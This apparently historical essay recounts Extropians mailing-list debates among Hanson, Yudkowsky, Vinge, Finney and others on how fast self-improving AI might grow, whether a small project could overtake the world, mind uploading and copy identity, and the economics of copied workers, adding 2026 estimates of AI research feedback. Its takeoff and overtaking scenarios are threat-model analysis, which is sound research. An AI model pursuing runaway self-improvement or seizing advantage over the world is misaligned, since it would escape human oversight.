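Uploading first is better when q × (1 − p) is larger than d × p, where p is the chance that building AI goes well, q is the chance that uploading succeeds, and d is the chance of disaster while waiting for it. If p is 30 per cent and q is 10 per cent, uploading first is better as long as d is below about 23 per cent, even though the AI's odds are three times as good. With Yudkowsky's 0.1 per cent for q, d would have to be below about 0.23 per cent, and he thought waiting was far more dangerous than that.

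Den Otter conceded that Yudkowsky's approach made sense "as a last desperate effort of a dying race" if nanotechnology was relatively easy and soon became uncontrollable, and if AI was much easier than upgrading humans. Yudkowsky replied that this was the situation. But den Otter also had a reason that did not depend on the odds of survival. In August 1999 he had called a fighting chance better than "meek surrender" to an AI, and "the morally correct thing to do". Anyone who values control for its own sake may rationally accept a lower chance of survival, but can no longer claim to put survival first.

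Both men mostly treated p as unaffected by waiting. In July 1999 Yudkowsky called the probability of a friendly superintelligence "absolute", meaning that nobody could raise it, although by March 2000 he thought careful design might make an AI's goals less fragile. Bostrom believed that people could improve the odds by preparing. If a delay raised p from 30 to 50 per cent, it would be worthwhile whenever d was below 40 per cent, even if nobody ever managed to upload.

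## The dispute over how fast machine intelligence would grow

Yudkowsky's case against den Otter assumed that self-improvement speeds itself up, so that whoever gets slightly ahead soon leaves everyone else behind. Members had already argued over that assumption in September 1998, when Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's essay. Thirteen written comments of up to 1,500 words each came first, and the list then had two weeks to argue, according to *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998).

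When the debate opened, Hanson (1998) complained in *Singularity discussion has begun* that conversations about the singularity usually covered too much ground to make progress. He asked members to concentrate on a few central issues and to clarify their claims before debating them.

### A billion years or a few

In *Singularity*, his first post as a participant, Hanson (1998) treated timing as the central issue. He thought most people would accept that if our descendants survive for another billion years and keep improving their technology, they may build superhuman AIs and a world we can hardly imagine. Vinge expected the AIs within a few decades and the unimaginable world within a few years after that. Hanson thought it was reasonable of Vinge to admit that the transition might be slower, but the admission was not an argument for a fast one.

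Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, so it works no faster than the world itself. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge reasoned that computers would run such simulations faster than brains do, so progress should jump again.

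Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors behind it, and he saw two problems with that idea. For a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, progress had accelerated greatly while human brains ran at the same speed. Since then processors had become much faster, but the growth of world output had not sped up much.

Finney replied that evening in one of the fifteen posts selected from the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He suggested that simulation might have little effect until it passed some threshold, and that there might still be too little computing power for it to matter. He expected computers to provide most of the world's thinking capacity within a few decades. If their problem-solving methods were also as good as people's, and their capacity reached thousands and then billions of times humanity's, the ability to solve problems might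 grow by a similar factor.

Hanson accepted this as a plausible way to think about growth. But he replied that if computing power kept growing at its present rate even after it dominated the economy, you would get "maybe a doubling time of every two years". He was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge.

Hanson's position was gradualist only in comparison with those of Vinge and Yudkowsky. In his version, the economy keeps doubling at the same pace, with no sudden change when a machine passes human level. But an economy that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, while one that grows at 3.5 per cent a year takes about twenty years to double.

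Finney also worried that laboratories would produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead and others hanging back. Hanson said that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the speed of absorbing change had long been one of the limits on growth. If he was right, faster invention alone would not speed up the economy much.

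### The recursive Moore's law

On 18 September Hanson quoted the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, from Yudkowsky's essay "Staring Into the Singularity". The argument started from Moore's law, the observation that computers double in performance about every two years. Human engineers had achieved this with brains that never got any faster. At that rate, Yudkowsky wrote, computers would match the human brain in about 2035.

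After that the computers could do the research. A group of human-equivalent machines spends two years doubling the speed of computers. The machines now run on the faster hardware, so their next two years of work take one year on the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches four years without passing it, even though the doublings never stop. The first three take three and a half years, and all the rest fit into the last six months. Yudkowsky therefore wrote that computing power goes to infinity six months after the third doubling, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

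A smooth version of the calculation makes it easier to see which assumption causes the explosion. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let C be computing power, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dC/dt = k × C^p

Here t is time in years, and k is about 0.35, the growth rate at which C would double every two years if the rate stayed constant. The exponent p measures how strongly existing power feeds back into growth. With ordinary exponential growth, p is 1. Yudkowsky's researchers also think C times as fast, which adds another factor of C and makes p equal to 2. The solution is then

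C = 1 / (1 − kt)

and C becomes infinite when t reaches 1/k, after about 2.9 years. This is less than four years because the researchers benefit from each small improvement at once, instead of waiting for a complete doubling. Other values of p give very different futures:

| Exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | half as long | infinite after 2.9 years |
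| 1.5 | 29% shorter | infinite after 5.8 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | infinite after 29 years |
| 1 | the same | doubles every two years for ever |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | keeps growing, ever more slowly in percentage terms |

There is no explosion if p is 1 or less. Yudkowsky's story assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of thinking, which makes p equal to 2. If each doubling took twice as much thinking as the last, the faster researchers would only just keep up. Then p would be 1, and growth would match Hanson's economy, which doubles every two years.

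Yudkowsky replied in less than three hours. He had meant the passage as an introduction to positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it", and he agreed that the scenario was implausible. He said nothing justified an endless series of doublings, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. The scenario also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, which was why he had called it pessimistic. He meant it to show only that once machines can affect the speed of progress, we can no longer use the human record to predict how fast progress will be.

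That claim is much easier to defend, but it does not imply an explosion. He added that positive feedback vastly speeds things up and tends to push them to extremes. But every row of the table has positive feedback, including the last, where more computing power still produces more growth.

### Who was supposed to be doing the thinking

Hanson asked whose computing power determined the rate of progress in Yudkowsky's model. If it was all of humanity's, hardware should have improved as the population grew. But for most of history there was no computer hardware to improve, and the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in hardware's doubling times. He also wondered why the model left out animal brains.

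The other possibility was that only people who work on computer hardware count. Their number had grown over the previous half-century, but Hanson did not think the doubling time had fallen in proportion, and he asked whether anyone had figures. He did not expect doubling the research staff next year to halve the doubling time, just as putting many people to work on computers in 1700 would not have helped much.

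This is good evidence about having more researchers, but Yudkowsky was writing about faster ones. A thousand people cannot always do in a year what one person could do in a thousand years, because some steps have to wait for others. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster doesn't have this problem, at least until he needs an experimental result or a new factory, which takes as long as before.

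Hanson made a more general objection in his original comment on Vinge, and it applies to both cases. People make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Students learn how to learn, for example, but the gains from more schooling eventually shrink. He wrote that for decades computers had made engineers much more capable without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder too.

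Sullivan made a related point the same day. Yudkowsky had credited past progress to "constant, unenhanced minds", but Sullivan argued that engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and he doubted that they could have built current chips without the previous ones. In his view, this feedback loop had already produced steady exponential growth. He expected computers to take over more of the thinking, but saw no reason why this should make growth explosive.

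Sullivan also thought it misleading to compare total computing power with total brainpower, because human brains use most of their capacity for seeing, hearing, talking and "surviving office politics", and very little for designing chips. A computer far less powerful than a brain might therefore match an engineer at design, so machines could start to matter earlier than Yudkowsky's 2035. But they would then take over research step by step, as they already had in chip layout, which makes a sudden jump less likely.

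### Yudkowsky's own model

On 11 September Yudkowsky argued that battles between analogies are basically unresolvable, and that people could only debate the singularity usefully by examining a specific AI design. Hanson replied on 17 September that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth, by which Hanson meant sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. He asked which comparisons Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, suggesting the evolution of life, the growth of cities and the progress of AI research, among others. If none counted, he wanted a short statement of the theory and an explanation of what evidence could support it.

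The request was fair because Yudkowsky's design existed only on paper, so nobody could observe how it would behave. Hanson's comparisons were at least to real events, although none involved a mind that could rewrite itself.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky had set out a theory relating three quantities: the computing power an AI can use, how efficiently it turns that power into intelligence, and the resulting intelligence. A more intelligent AI can rewrite its code to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. If each gain is smaller than the last, the process dies out, and Yudkowsky said that the AI had bottlenecked. For instance, if the first gain is 1 and each later gain is 80 per cent as large as the one before, the gains add up to 5. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the process keeps going, and he called the place where this begins the Transcend Point.

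Yudkowsky knew that feedback does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. He guessed that a seed AI would be stuck below human level until it understood its own architecture, and would then improve in a "sharp snap upwards" and quickly pass human intelligence.

Max More objected that human-level AI need not lead quickly to superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and strengthened it by suggesting that because all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, progress may tend to stall at that level. He said several times that More could be right.

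Yudkowsky answered that evolution, not human intelligence, produced the human brain and the processes that wire each brain as it grows, so the human case does not show what happens when a mind of that level redesigns itself. An AI with human abilities would also keep the advantages of a computer. He imagined Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, with the chess computer Deep Blue built into his mind. As Kasparov wondered how to get his queen to a square, Deep Blue would check a million moves in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky thought an AI short of computing power might stay at human level for a while, but for no more than ten years.

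More also objected that even a superintelligence would need money, the cooperation of slower people and institutions, and time to change physical things, so he expected only a surge of progress. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to remove most of these delays, but acknowledged that he had only an amateur's knowledge of the subject and was taking Drexler's word for it.

Yudkowsky thought a rapid takeoff required AI. On 12 September he told Finney that improving human intelligence is a slow cycle because people must first invent the technology and then use it on themselves, whereas an AI could rewrite itself directly.

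He gave more specific dates than anyone else. On 18 September he wrote that, given as much computing power as a human brain and a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With substantially less computing power, it would probably take ten years and a large part of the Internet of the day. He concluded that humanity already had everything it needed, and he put the point of no return in 1996.

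His evidence for all this was his own belief that he could do it. He never got the Manhattan Project that the forecast assumed, so it was never properly tested, but later events count against it. The institute he founded in 2000 had not built a seed AI by 2010, the latest date in his own plan. The interval of an hour to a year is a separate claim, and one could still believe it after rejecting the five-year forecast.

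### Superhuman firms and observant insects

Other members questioned whether superhuman intelligence would be as new, or as mysterious, as Vinge supposed. On 13 September Sullivan argued that companies are already superhuman. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and a chief executive's decisions rest on more analysis than one person could do. Prices, contracts, writing and law let people combine into organisations for a project and separate when it ends. He concluded that, in terms of superhuman achievement, "the Singularity happened already", or was still under way.

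Sullivan expected direct links between brains to change individual lives enormously, but to have little effect beyond the individual except to make organisations more efficient. National income might rise only modestly even as human minds merged.

The comparison with firms is a good argument against the idea that anything more capable than a person must set off an intelligence explosion. Firms have existed for centuries without causing one, even though some design tools that make firms more productive. But firms are made of people, who think at human speed, take twenty years to raise and cannot be copied. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on a machine without those limits, so the comparison is weak evidence against it.

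In a post of 7 September, Finney challenged the claim that people can understand posthumans no better than insects understand people. He argued that insects do rather well. A butterfly that flies away from a large animal has made a correct prediction about some humans, even though it understands nothing, and fleas, lice and cockroaches live off people successfully. He thought people might likewise predict simple things about superintelligences without grasping their thoughts, and suggested that Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution might be such predictions.

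Whether anything about the world after the singularity could be predicted mattered to the dispute about speed, because if nothing could, neither Hanson's doubling times nor Yudkowsky's range of an hour to a year would mean anything. Finney's argument is limited, though, because predicting the kinds of behaviour we already know would not warn us of others, just as a cockroach can run from a foot but cannot conceive of a company that makes insecticide.

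### Vinge's ranking and the end of the focused debate

On 16 September Hanson posted a reply from Vinge, who reduced his position to two points. Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence looked achievable within a few more years or decades of progress, and that the progress after it would be harder to understand than past advances. He said he had not meant to specify what the posthuman world would look like, though he enjoyed speculating about it.

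Vinge then ranked the scenarios from most to least probable, adding that it was "really foolish" to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution", meaning a network of very many small processors.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage the complexity of large systems.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines are merging into one global organism.

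Vinge, who had popularised the singularity, ranked a hard takeoff as the most likely outcome and no singularity at all as the second. He gave no probabilities, so it is unclear whether he thought a hard takeoff was likely or only less unlikely than the many alternatives. He expected intelligence amplification to develop slowly but perhaps explosively once it came, and he thought Metaman would probably mean a very gentle takeoff. At an AI conference in 1982, an audience member had told him that the Metaman version had already happened centuries ago, which was close to Sullivan's view.

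About half an hour later Hanson conceded defeat, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had built the discussion around Vinge because he thought Vinge's concept was definite enough to hold everyone's attention. He now concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when superhumans do. In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but they were not part of the concept, and Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend them. Hanson thought Drexler had behaved in much the same way about nanotechnology.

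Five days earlier, Hanson had said that if Vinge could not or would not defend his claims, he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky quoted this in his reply, saying that his own analysis should count too and that Vinge was busy. Hanson resisted at first, arguing that each member had a private version of the singularity and that a debate about all of them at once would get nowhere. After Vinge replied, Hanson had no one else to press, so he turned to Yudkowsky's Moore's law argument on the 18th.

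Members kept discussing what "singularity" meant. Michael Lorrey thought it was a horizon that recedes as people become more intelligent, so nobody would ever reach it. On 19 September Vinge agreed that it might look that way to a person who was becoming superhuman. But he thought the change could be as great as the one from a four-cell embryo to a child, and that the embryo could hardly be said to have moved towards a horizon.

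### The rematch of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the subject again ten years later on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their exchange, published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), was about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a small project might overtake the rest of the world. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

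Hanson's real example was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the computer mouse, which it had invented, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. This argument was stronger than his 1998 one because it included an actual attempt to use better tools to build better tools.

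Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback had been too weak. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky 2008), a later post in the debate, compared self-improvement to investing, where wealth grows exponentially only if the investor keeps reinvesting the interest. In a comment below the post, Yudkowsky wrote that Engelbart had in effect bought some bonds, but that they paid too little for him to buy many more. He also asked in the post what would happen if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to use computers ten years out of date, or received computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen or seventeen. He thus largely accepted Hanson's observation that better computers had not sped up Moore's law. One commenter objected, as Sullivan might have, that nobody could simulate modern chips on old machines.

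The result would be different if the engineers themselves ran on the chips. Let y be the time they have spent thinking and s their speed. If speed grows exponentially with thinking time, then s = e^y, and because faster engineers do more thinking per calendar year, dy/dt = e^y. As in the recursive Moore's law, speed then grows at a rate equal to its own square and becomes infinite at a finite date. Engineers running on chips six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times faster in calendar time.

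Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", as he had in effect done ten years earlier, but this time he said more about how it could fail. If ten years of thinking produced no better chips, the engineers would be stuck for ten years of their own time. Hanson objected that the model left out parts of even the simplest standard growth models, and that positive feedback loops do not always accelerate. Yudkowsky answered that most AIs would not take off, and that a self-improving process can stall for a billion years if its returns are flat. By then they agreed on the mathematics but, with no real AI to measure, disagreed about which curve one would follow.

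### Measuring the feedback

AI systems now help with AI research, and some researchers have tried to estimate how strong this feedback loop is. The most direct attempt is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). It measures progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on one basic test fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

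The model by Cunningham and colleagues depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Here it is the percentage by which algorithmic progress speeds up when algorithms are 1 per cent better. Two effects contribute to it. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find the next ones. To calculate the total, they multiply the elasticities of the two steps in the second effect and add the elasticity of the first.

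Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect of past discoveries is 0.3, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which plays the same role as p in the illustration above. If the total is below 1, progress slows down without more researchers or computers. At exactly 1, progress is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates by itself. If AI became twice as useful in research, the 0.8 would become 1.6 and the total would rise to 1.1.

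For ordinary industries, from farming to semiconductors, Cunningham and colleagues report elasticities well below 1, so steady progress takes more and more research effort. Hanson's impression about hardware researchers was right. The same finding counts against I. J. Good's view that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion, because they might not if better designs became hard enough to find.

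For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, came into use. They conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration is happening now, but they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

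The 9 per cent is a rough calculation from speed-ups that AI engineers reported, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Engineering is also only part of research, so a better AI will help less than the engineers' reports suggest if laboratories run short of computers for experiments, good data or human judgment about what to try. AI's usefulness could also jump if it learned to do the last tasks that still have to wait for people.

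Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published an estimate more favourable to Yudkowsky in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*. The paper finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. On this estimate, if AI did all the research, the feedback would be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and systems could become dramatically more advanced within months on the same computers. The paper treats the fixed supply of computing power as a major obstacle to such rapid progress.

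The two estimates could both be right, because they are about different situations. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is accelerating its own progress today, while people still do much of the work. Forethought asks what would happen once people were no longer needed. If both are right, growth would look as Hanson expected until fairly late, and then more like the sudden jump Yudkowsky expected.

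*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of runaway growth at a stability boundary rather than a particular level of intelligence. Max More and Yudkowsky had argued about whether progress would stall at human level, but that level has no special importance in this account. An AI less able than a person could start a runaway process if it were cheap and good at the right tasks, while a more able one might not if every idea had to wait for a slow experiment.

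AI research could also accelerate while the wider economy lags. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most work requires, and the narrow ones could improve rapidly without the broad ones. Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of machine intelligence and Hanson of world output, so each would then have been partly right.

According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, existing tests measure parts of the self-improvement loop but do not yet show how much a gain in an AI's research ability speeds up later research. AI companies hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Hanson made a similar request when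 he asked the list whether anyone had figures on hardware researchers.

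## The debates over copying uploaded minds and what they would earn

Some proposed methods of uploading would destroy the brain to scan it. Such a procedure would offer a very long life if the resulting program were the same person, but it would be suicide if the program were somebody else. When a subscriber asked on 8 May 2000 why anyone would want an opinion on killing a copy of himself, Fabulich gave this as the reason. He added that computers copy data whenever they move or store it, so they would probably copy an upload too, even if nobody intended it.

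Copying also matters economically, since an employer who can copy one good worker has little need to hire a hundred. Members mostly discussed a copy's identity and earnings in separate threads, but the answers are connected, because people who don't mind ending a copy will make more copies.

### A person as a pattern

On 31 October 1996 James Rogers wrote that uploading would only start a second thread of consciousness that mistook itself for the first. Clark (1996) replied the next day that people are memories and feelings, rather than things that have them, as he took Rogers to believe. He described a person as an adjective, not a noun, "the way matter reacts when it is organized in certain ways", and pointed out that the matter in a body changes from year to year. He also compared a mind to the speed of a racing car, since a second car can have exactly the same speed and nobody thinks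 the speed is hidden somewhere in one of them.

The comparison shows how one pattern could exist in two places. But it gives a driver no reason to accept losing his own car because another is going just as fast, and people who wanted their own consciousness to continue were in much the same position.

Clark's strongest thought experiment is a comic story he posted in February 1996 and repeated for newcomers on 6 November. In *What am I?* (Clark, 1996) the narrator, also John Clark, builds a machine that duplicates him atom by atom. He and his double panic, draw their guns and pull the triggers. The double's gun jams, and the narrator buries him in the back yard. He then realizes that he may be the copy. He feels the same as before, but a copy would too. A videotape would settle the matter, but he is afraid to watch it. When he finally does, he learns he is the copy and decides it can't make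 any difference, because he feels the same.

It is hard to see how survival could depend on a fact that changes nothing in anyone's memory, character or experience. The obvious reply is that the narrator is content only because he is the one who lived, and that the man in the back yard wanted to go on living too. Harvey Newstrom, a security consultant and the most persistent defender of the opposing view, had complained that killing the original merely silences the only witness who would object.

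Clark's story also exposes a weakness in his own position. Five days before he repeated the story, he told Rogers that "if I think I've survived then I have". In the last instalment, a private detective rebuilds the narrator from the machine's maintenance logs. The new Clark has blue skin and a tail, calculates that 8 times 9 is 73, remembers always hating the Extropians, and concludes that there is nothing wrong with his mind. A copy's confidence is therefore no evidence that it is accurate, so somebody else would have to check.

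### The original who is still alive

Newstrom wanted his present consciousness to continue, and a perfect duplicate elsewhere would not give him that. In July 1998 he imagined copying a person without harming the original, and he thought neither of the two would agree to die because the other would live. The case is strong because it requires neither a soul nor a flaw in the copy. Even though the pattern survives in the other person, the one who has to die seems to lose everything.

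On 12 July Finney replied with a chain of cases about someone who is already an upload:

1. An operator pauses the program for a moment and then resumes it.
2. The operator resumes it on a different machine.
3. The computer contains two of every part, side by side, and the operator removes the duplicates.
4. Two separate computers run the program in perfect step, and the operator switches one of them off for good.

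Computers that share their time among several programs constantly pause each one, so hardly anyone would call the pause a death. Each later case differs only a little from the one before. Finney asked Newstrom to say at which case in the chain the person dies, and why at that one.

He then made the steps smaller still, imagining a computer with wires twice as thick as necessary and a divider down the middle of each that can be switched between conducting and insulating. Finney also supposed that no electron ever crosses the divider, so that the switch alters no electron's path. On 16 July Newstrom repeated that cutting the wires in half would kill nobody, but he thought that switching the divider to insulate would turn one individual into two. If no electron ever crossed the divider, he answered, the circuits were already divided. He also expected the halves to diverge, since they would have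 to take turns using the disk and the printer.

The printer doesn't matter, because Finney could specify that both halves receive identical inputs. Newstrom's other answer is consistent, since he was counting circuits, but it means that the number of people can change without any of them noticing. Finney took the opposite view. On another mailing list that November, he wrote that if 100 identical copies of you exist and someone kills 50, you are still alive, because there was only ever one consciousness.

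On 14 November 1997, Finney presented Newstrom with a thought experiment from Lee Corbin, another subscriber. One button erases your last five minutes of memory and returns your brain to its earlier state. Another painlessly kills you and wakes a copy made five minutes ago. You lose the same five minutes either way, and the only difference is which brain carries on. Newstrom's later messages suggest that he would have treated the buttons differently. On 7 May 2000 he wrote that he would rather have his memory wiped and remain conscious than have someone delete him and create a new consciousness with all his memories.

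On 20 July 1998, Peter McCluskey addressed the question of what continues when a mind is copied. He argued that a copy has the same kind of causal link to the original as a person has to whoever went to sleep in his bed the night before. He also imagined a process that takes apart some percentage of the atoms in a brain and puts them back a microsecond later, and asked whether the percentage matters. Any particular percentage looks like an arbitrary cutoff.

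Newstrom accepted only one method of uploading, replacing his neurons one at a time with artificial ones. In *The Copy Question*, Newstrom (1999) himself noticed a difficulty with this method. Someone could collect the discarded neurons and reassemble them into a brain that would also feel that it was Newstrom. He concluded that gradual replacement helps only because there is never more than one of him at a time. But a scanner that destroys the brain as it reads it also leaves only one. In December 2000 he added that gradual replacement does not end anyone's existence. His opponents said the same about destructive scanning.

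Yudkowsky had already described a harder version on 16 September 1997. In it, two synchronised copies of a program exchange parts little by little, until the original consists entirely of copied code and the copy of original code. Nothing inside either program changes at any stage. He asked which one is you halfway through and which is you at the end.

### Max More's dissertation

More had discussed much of this in his 1995 doctoral dissertation, which Gregory Sullivan pointed out to list members in October 1997. More built on the work of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a person's survival consists only in certain physical and mental facts, above all the links of memory, intention and character between earlier and later stages of a life.

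If so, the links between the earlier and later person must have the right cause, and philosophers disagree about which causes count. *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (More, 2014) arranges the answers from strict to lax. The strictest requires the normal cause, which is the survival of the brain. A looser view accepts any reliable process. More argued for a still looser one, on which the cause can be indirect or unreliable as long as the earlier person plays a crucial part in bringing about the later one. The laxest view requires only an exact resemblance, with no causal connection. More's example is a booth in Los Angeles that scans a traveller, breaks his body into atoms and sends the information to Tokyo, where another booth rebuilds the body from new atoms. The traveller dies in Los Angeles on the strictest view but arrives in Tokyo on More's. A destructive upload is the same kind of case,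 except that a computer replaces the new body.

Copies that exist at the same time are harder for a theory of this sort to explain. If B and C are both the same person as A, they must be the same person as each other, yet they lead separate lives. Parfit avoided the contradiction by adding a condition that a copy is the same person as the original only if nobody else is also continuous with the original. In June 2001 one subscriber instead accepted that A, B and C are all one person.

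Parfit's condition has an odd result, which More illustrated with a case from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Surgeons move half of a dying man's brain into a new body, but the old body stays alive for another hour. If it had died at once, the man would have survived in the new body. Nozick thought it unfair for a person to be "doomed by an echo of his former self", and suggested that the person might move to the new body when the old one dies. More could find no clear rule for how long an overlap is too long. In the case of uploading, whether the program is you could therefore depend on how quickly the technicians dispose of your body.

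More also denied that people should care about their later selves only in proportion to how much of the present self remains. Someone who keeps half of his characteristics may have lost the rest and gained nothing, or may have added so much over several centuries that the surviving half is now a small part of him. Almost everyone would choose the second future. This view suited people who hoped to become posthuman. According to *Abstract* (More, 2014), his summary of the dissertation, philosophers had often overrated memory in particular. Newstrom went further and told Fabulich that he wanted to preserve nothing of his present self except the stream of consciousness, so that he would be there to enjoy being "the god-like Harvey".

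### Agreement about the disagreement

That exchange, on 7 May 2000, was the most productive. Fabulich pointed out that no experiment could check whether a copy was "really me", so Newstrom could object only that the definition did not serve his goals. Newstrom agreed, and called this an important point that earlier rounds had missed. People wanted to save different things, such as their memories, bodies or an unbroken consciousness, and nobody had been able to separate these before.

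Two people can agree on every fact about a procedure and still make different choices without either making a mistake in reasoning. Agreement on the facts did not end the threads.

In May 2001 a member noted that the copy question was asked frequently but had no agreed answer, which another member found embarrassing for a list with standards. Two months later a subscriber who had published a story about the problem wrote that the debate kept returning to the same points, and that he was not prepared to undergo rapid destructive uploading. In *A view on cryonics*, posted to the successor list in September 2004, Yudkowsky held that duplication produces two originals rather than an original and a copy.

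Some people who identified with their pattern still did not regard copies as disposable. In August 1998 one subscriber said that 999 of his 1,000 copies would gladly accept "voluntary amnesia". Clark asked whether the subscriber would also kill himself if Clark, an imperfect copy of him, proved happier and more successful. Another subscriber planned to divide 1,000 hours of work among 100 copies, who would each work ten hours, write down what they had learned and end themselves while he went on holiday. Hanson replied that after a year of this, a new copy would face 2,600 sets of notes and would not have worked for a year.

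### Why uploads might come before AI

Hanson had been thinking about copies as workers since before the list existed. On the last day of 1990, he told an internet newsgroup on nanotechnology in *Down and Out in Nanoland* (Hanson, 1990) that most people might one day live near the edge of poverty. He developed the idea in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an essay for *Extropy*. In the acknowledgements, he names Finney, More, Szabo, Vinge and Moravec among others, and says that many of the discussions behind the essay took place on the list, so it preserves some of the thinking from the list's private years.

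Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent program from scratch would be very hard. Researchers might still learn how a synapse or a brain cell responds to its neighbours, record the state and connections of every one in a single brain, and run the whole model on a computer. He compared this to moving software to a new type of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the software. His argument required only that some people would volunteer and that the copies would do useful work, so he did not need to settle whether a copy would be the same person as the original.

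Vinge agreed that this route was easier to believe in. On 16 September 1998 he wrote that uploading "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments", but that in its most conservative form it gives "only weak superhumanity" (Finney and colleagues). Uploads would run faster, but even if they never died they would remain within the limits of the original blueprint. Clark had conceded something similar to Rogers in 1996, when he expected immortality and a billion-fold increase in speed but little else. He added that uploads might need 100,000 years of research to design a better mind, which at that speed would take about an hour of ordinary time. If Clark's speeds were possible and research required only thought, uploads would soon become more than weakly superhuman.

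### What a copy would earn

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about having copies. When somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if it could earn enough to have a life worth living, perhaps even after repaying a loan for its own brain and body. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so she keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept. Human lawyers, and uploads who want more money, lose their jobs to her copies.

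Some invented numbers make the consequences clearer. Suppose that 100 people work in a small economy and earn $50,000 a year each. Wages make up half of all income, and the owners of land, buildings, machines and firms receive the other half. An upload does the same work as a person and costs $5,000 a year to run, including its hardware and electricity. Suppose also that the stock of other capital stays the same, and that output grows with the square root of the number of workers:

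Total output = $10 million × √(workers ÷ 100)

Wage = half of total output ÷ workers

| Workers, including 100 humans | Wage | Total output | Income of capital owners | Uploads' total earnings above running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $10m | $5m | none |
| 400 | $25,000 | $20m | $10m | $6m |
| 2,500 | $10,000 | $50m | $25m | $12m |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $100m | $50m | none |

The first copy earns almost $50,000 and costs $5,000, which leaves about $45,000 for the copy or for whoever paid to create it. This profit encourages more copying until there are 9,900 copies, because one more would cost more than it earned.

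Output has grown tenfold, and so has the income of capital owners. A person who lives on wages alone drops from $50,000 to $5,000, which may not pay for his food and rent. A person who also owns a hundredth of the capital goes from $100,000 to $505,000. The break-even point is an investment income of $5,000 before the uploads arrive, because it grows by $45,000, the same amount that wages fall. Hanson therefore advised readers to put money into mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to sell a share of their future earnings.

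The example leaves some things out. Investors would probably build more offices and machines, making room for more uploads before wages reached their lowest level. Hanson also expected jobs that depend on a human body to last longer, so janitors would be safer than programmers. He told Robert Bradbury in July 2000 that the first company to produce an upload might keep prices above cost for a while if its methods were hard to imitate. Wages would still end up at the same level once competitors arrived.

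### Voluntary limits and legal ones

Most people would not want to make thousands of copies of themselves who would be poor. Hanson accepted this, but pointed out that a few willing people are enough to bring wages down, as long as there are too many of them to agree among themselves to keep wages up. In the example above, 99 of the 100 people could refuse to be copied, and the hundredth could supply all 9,900 uploads.

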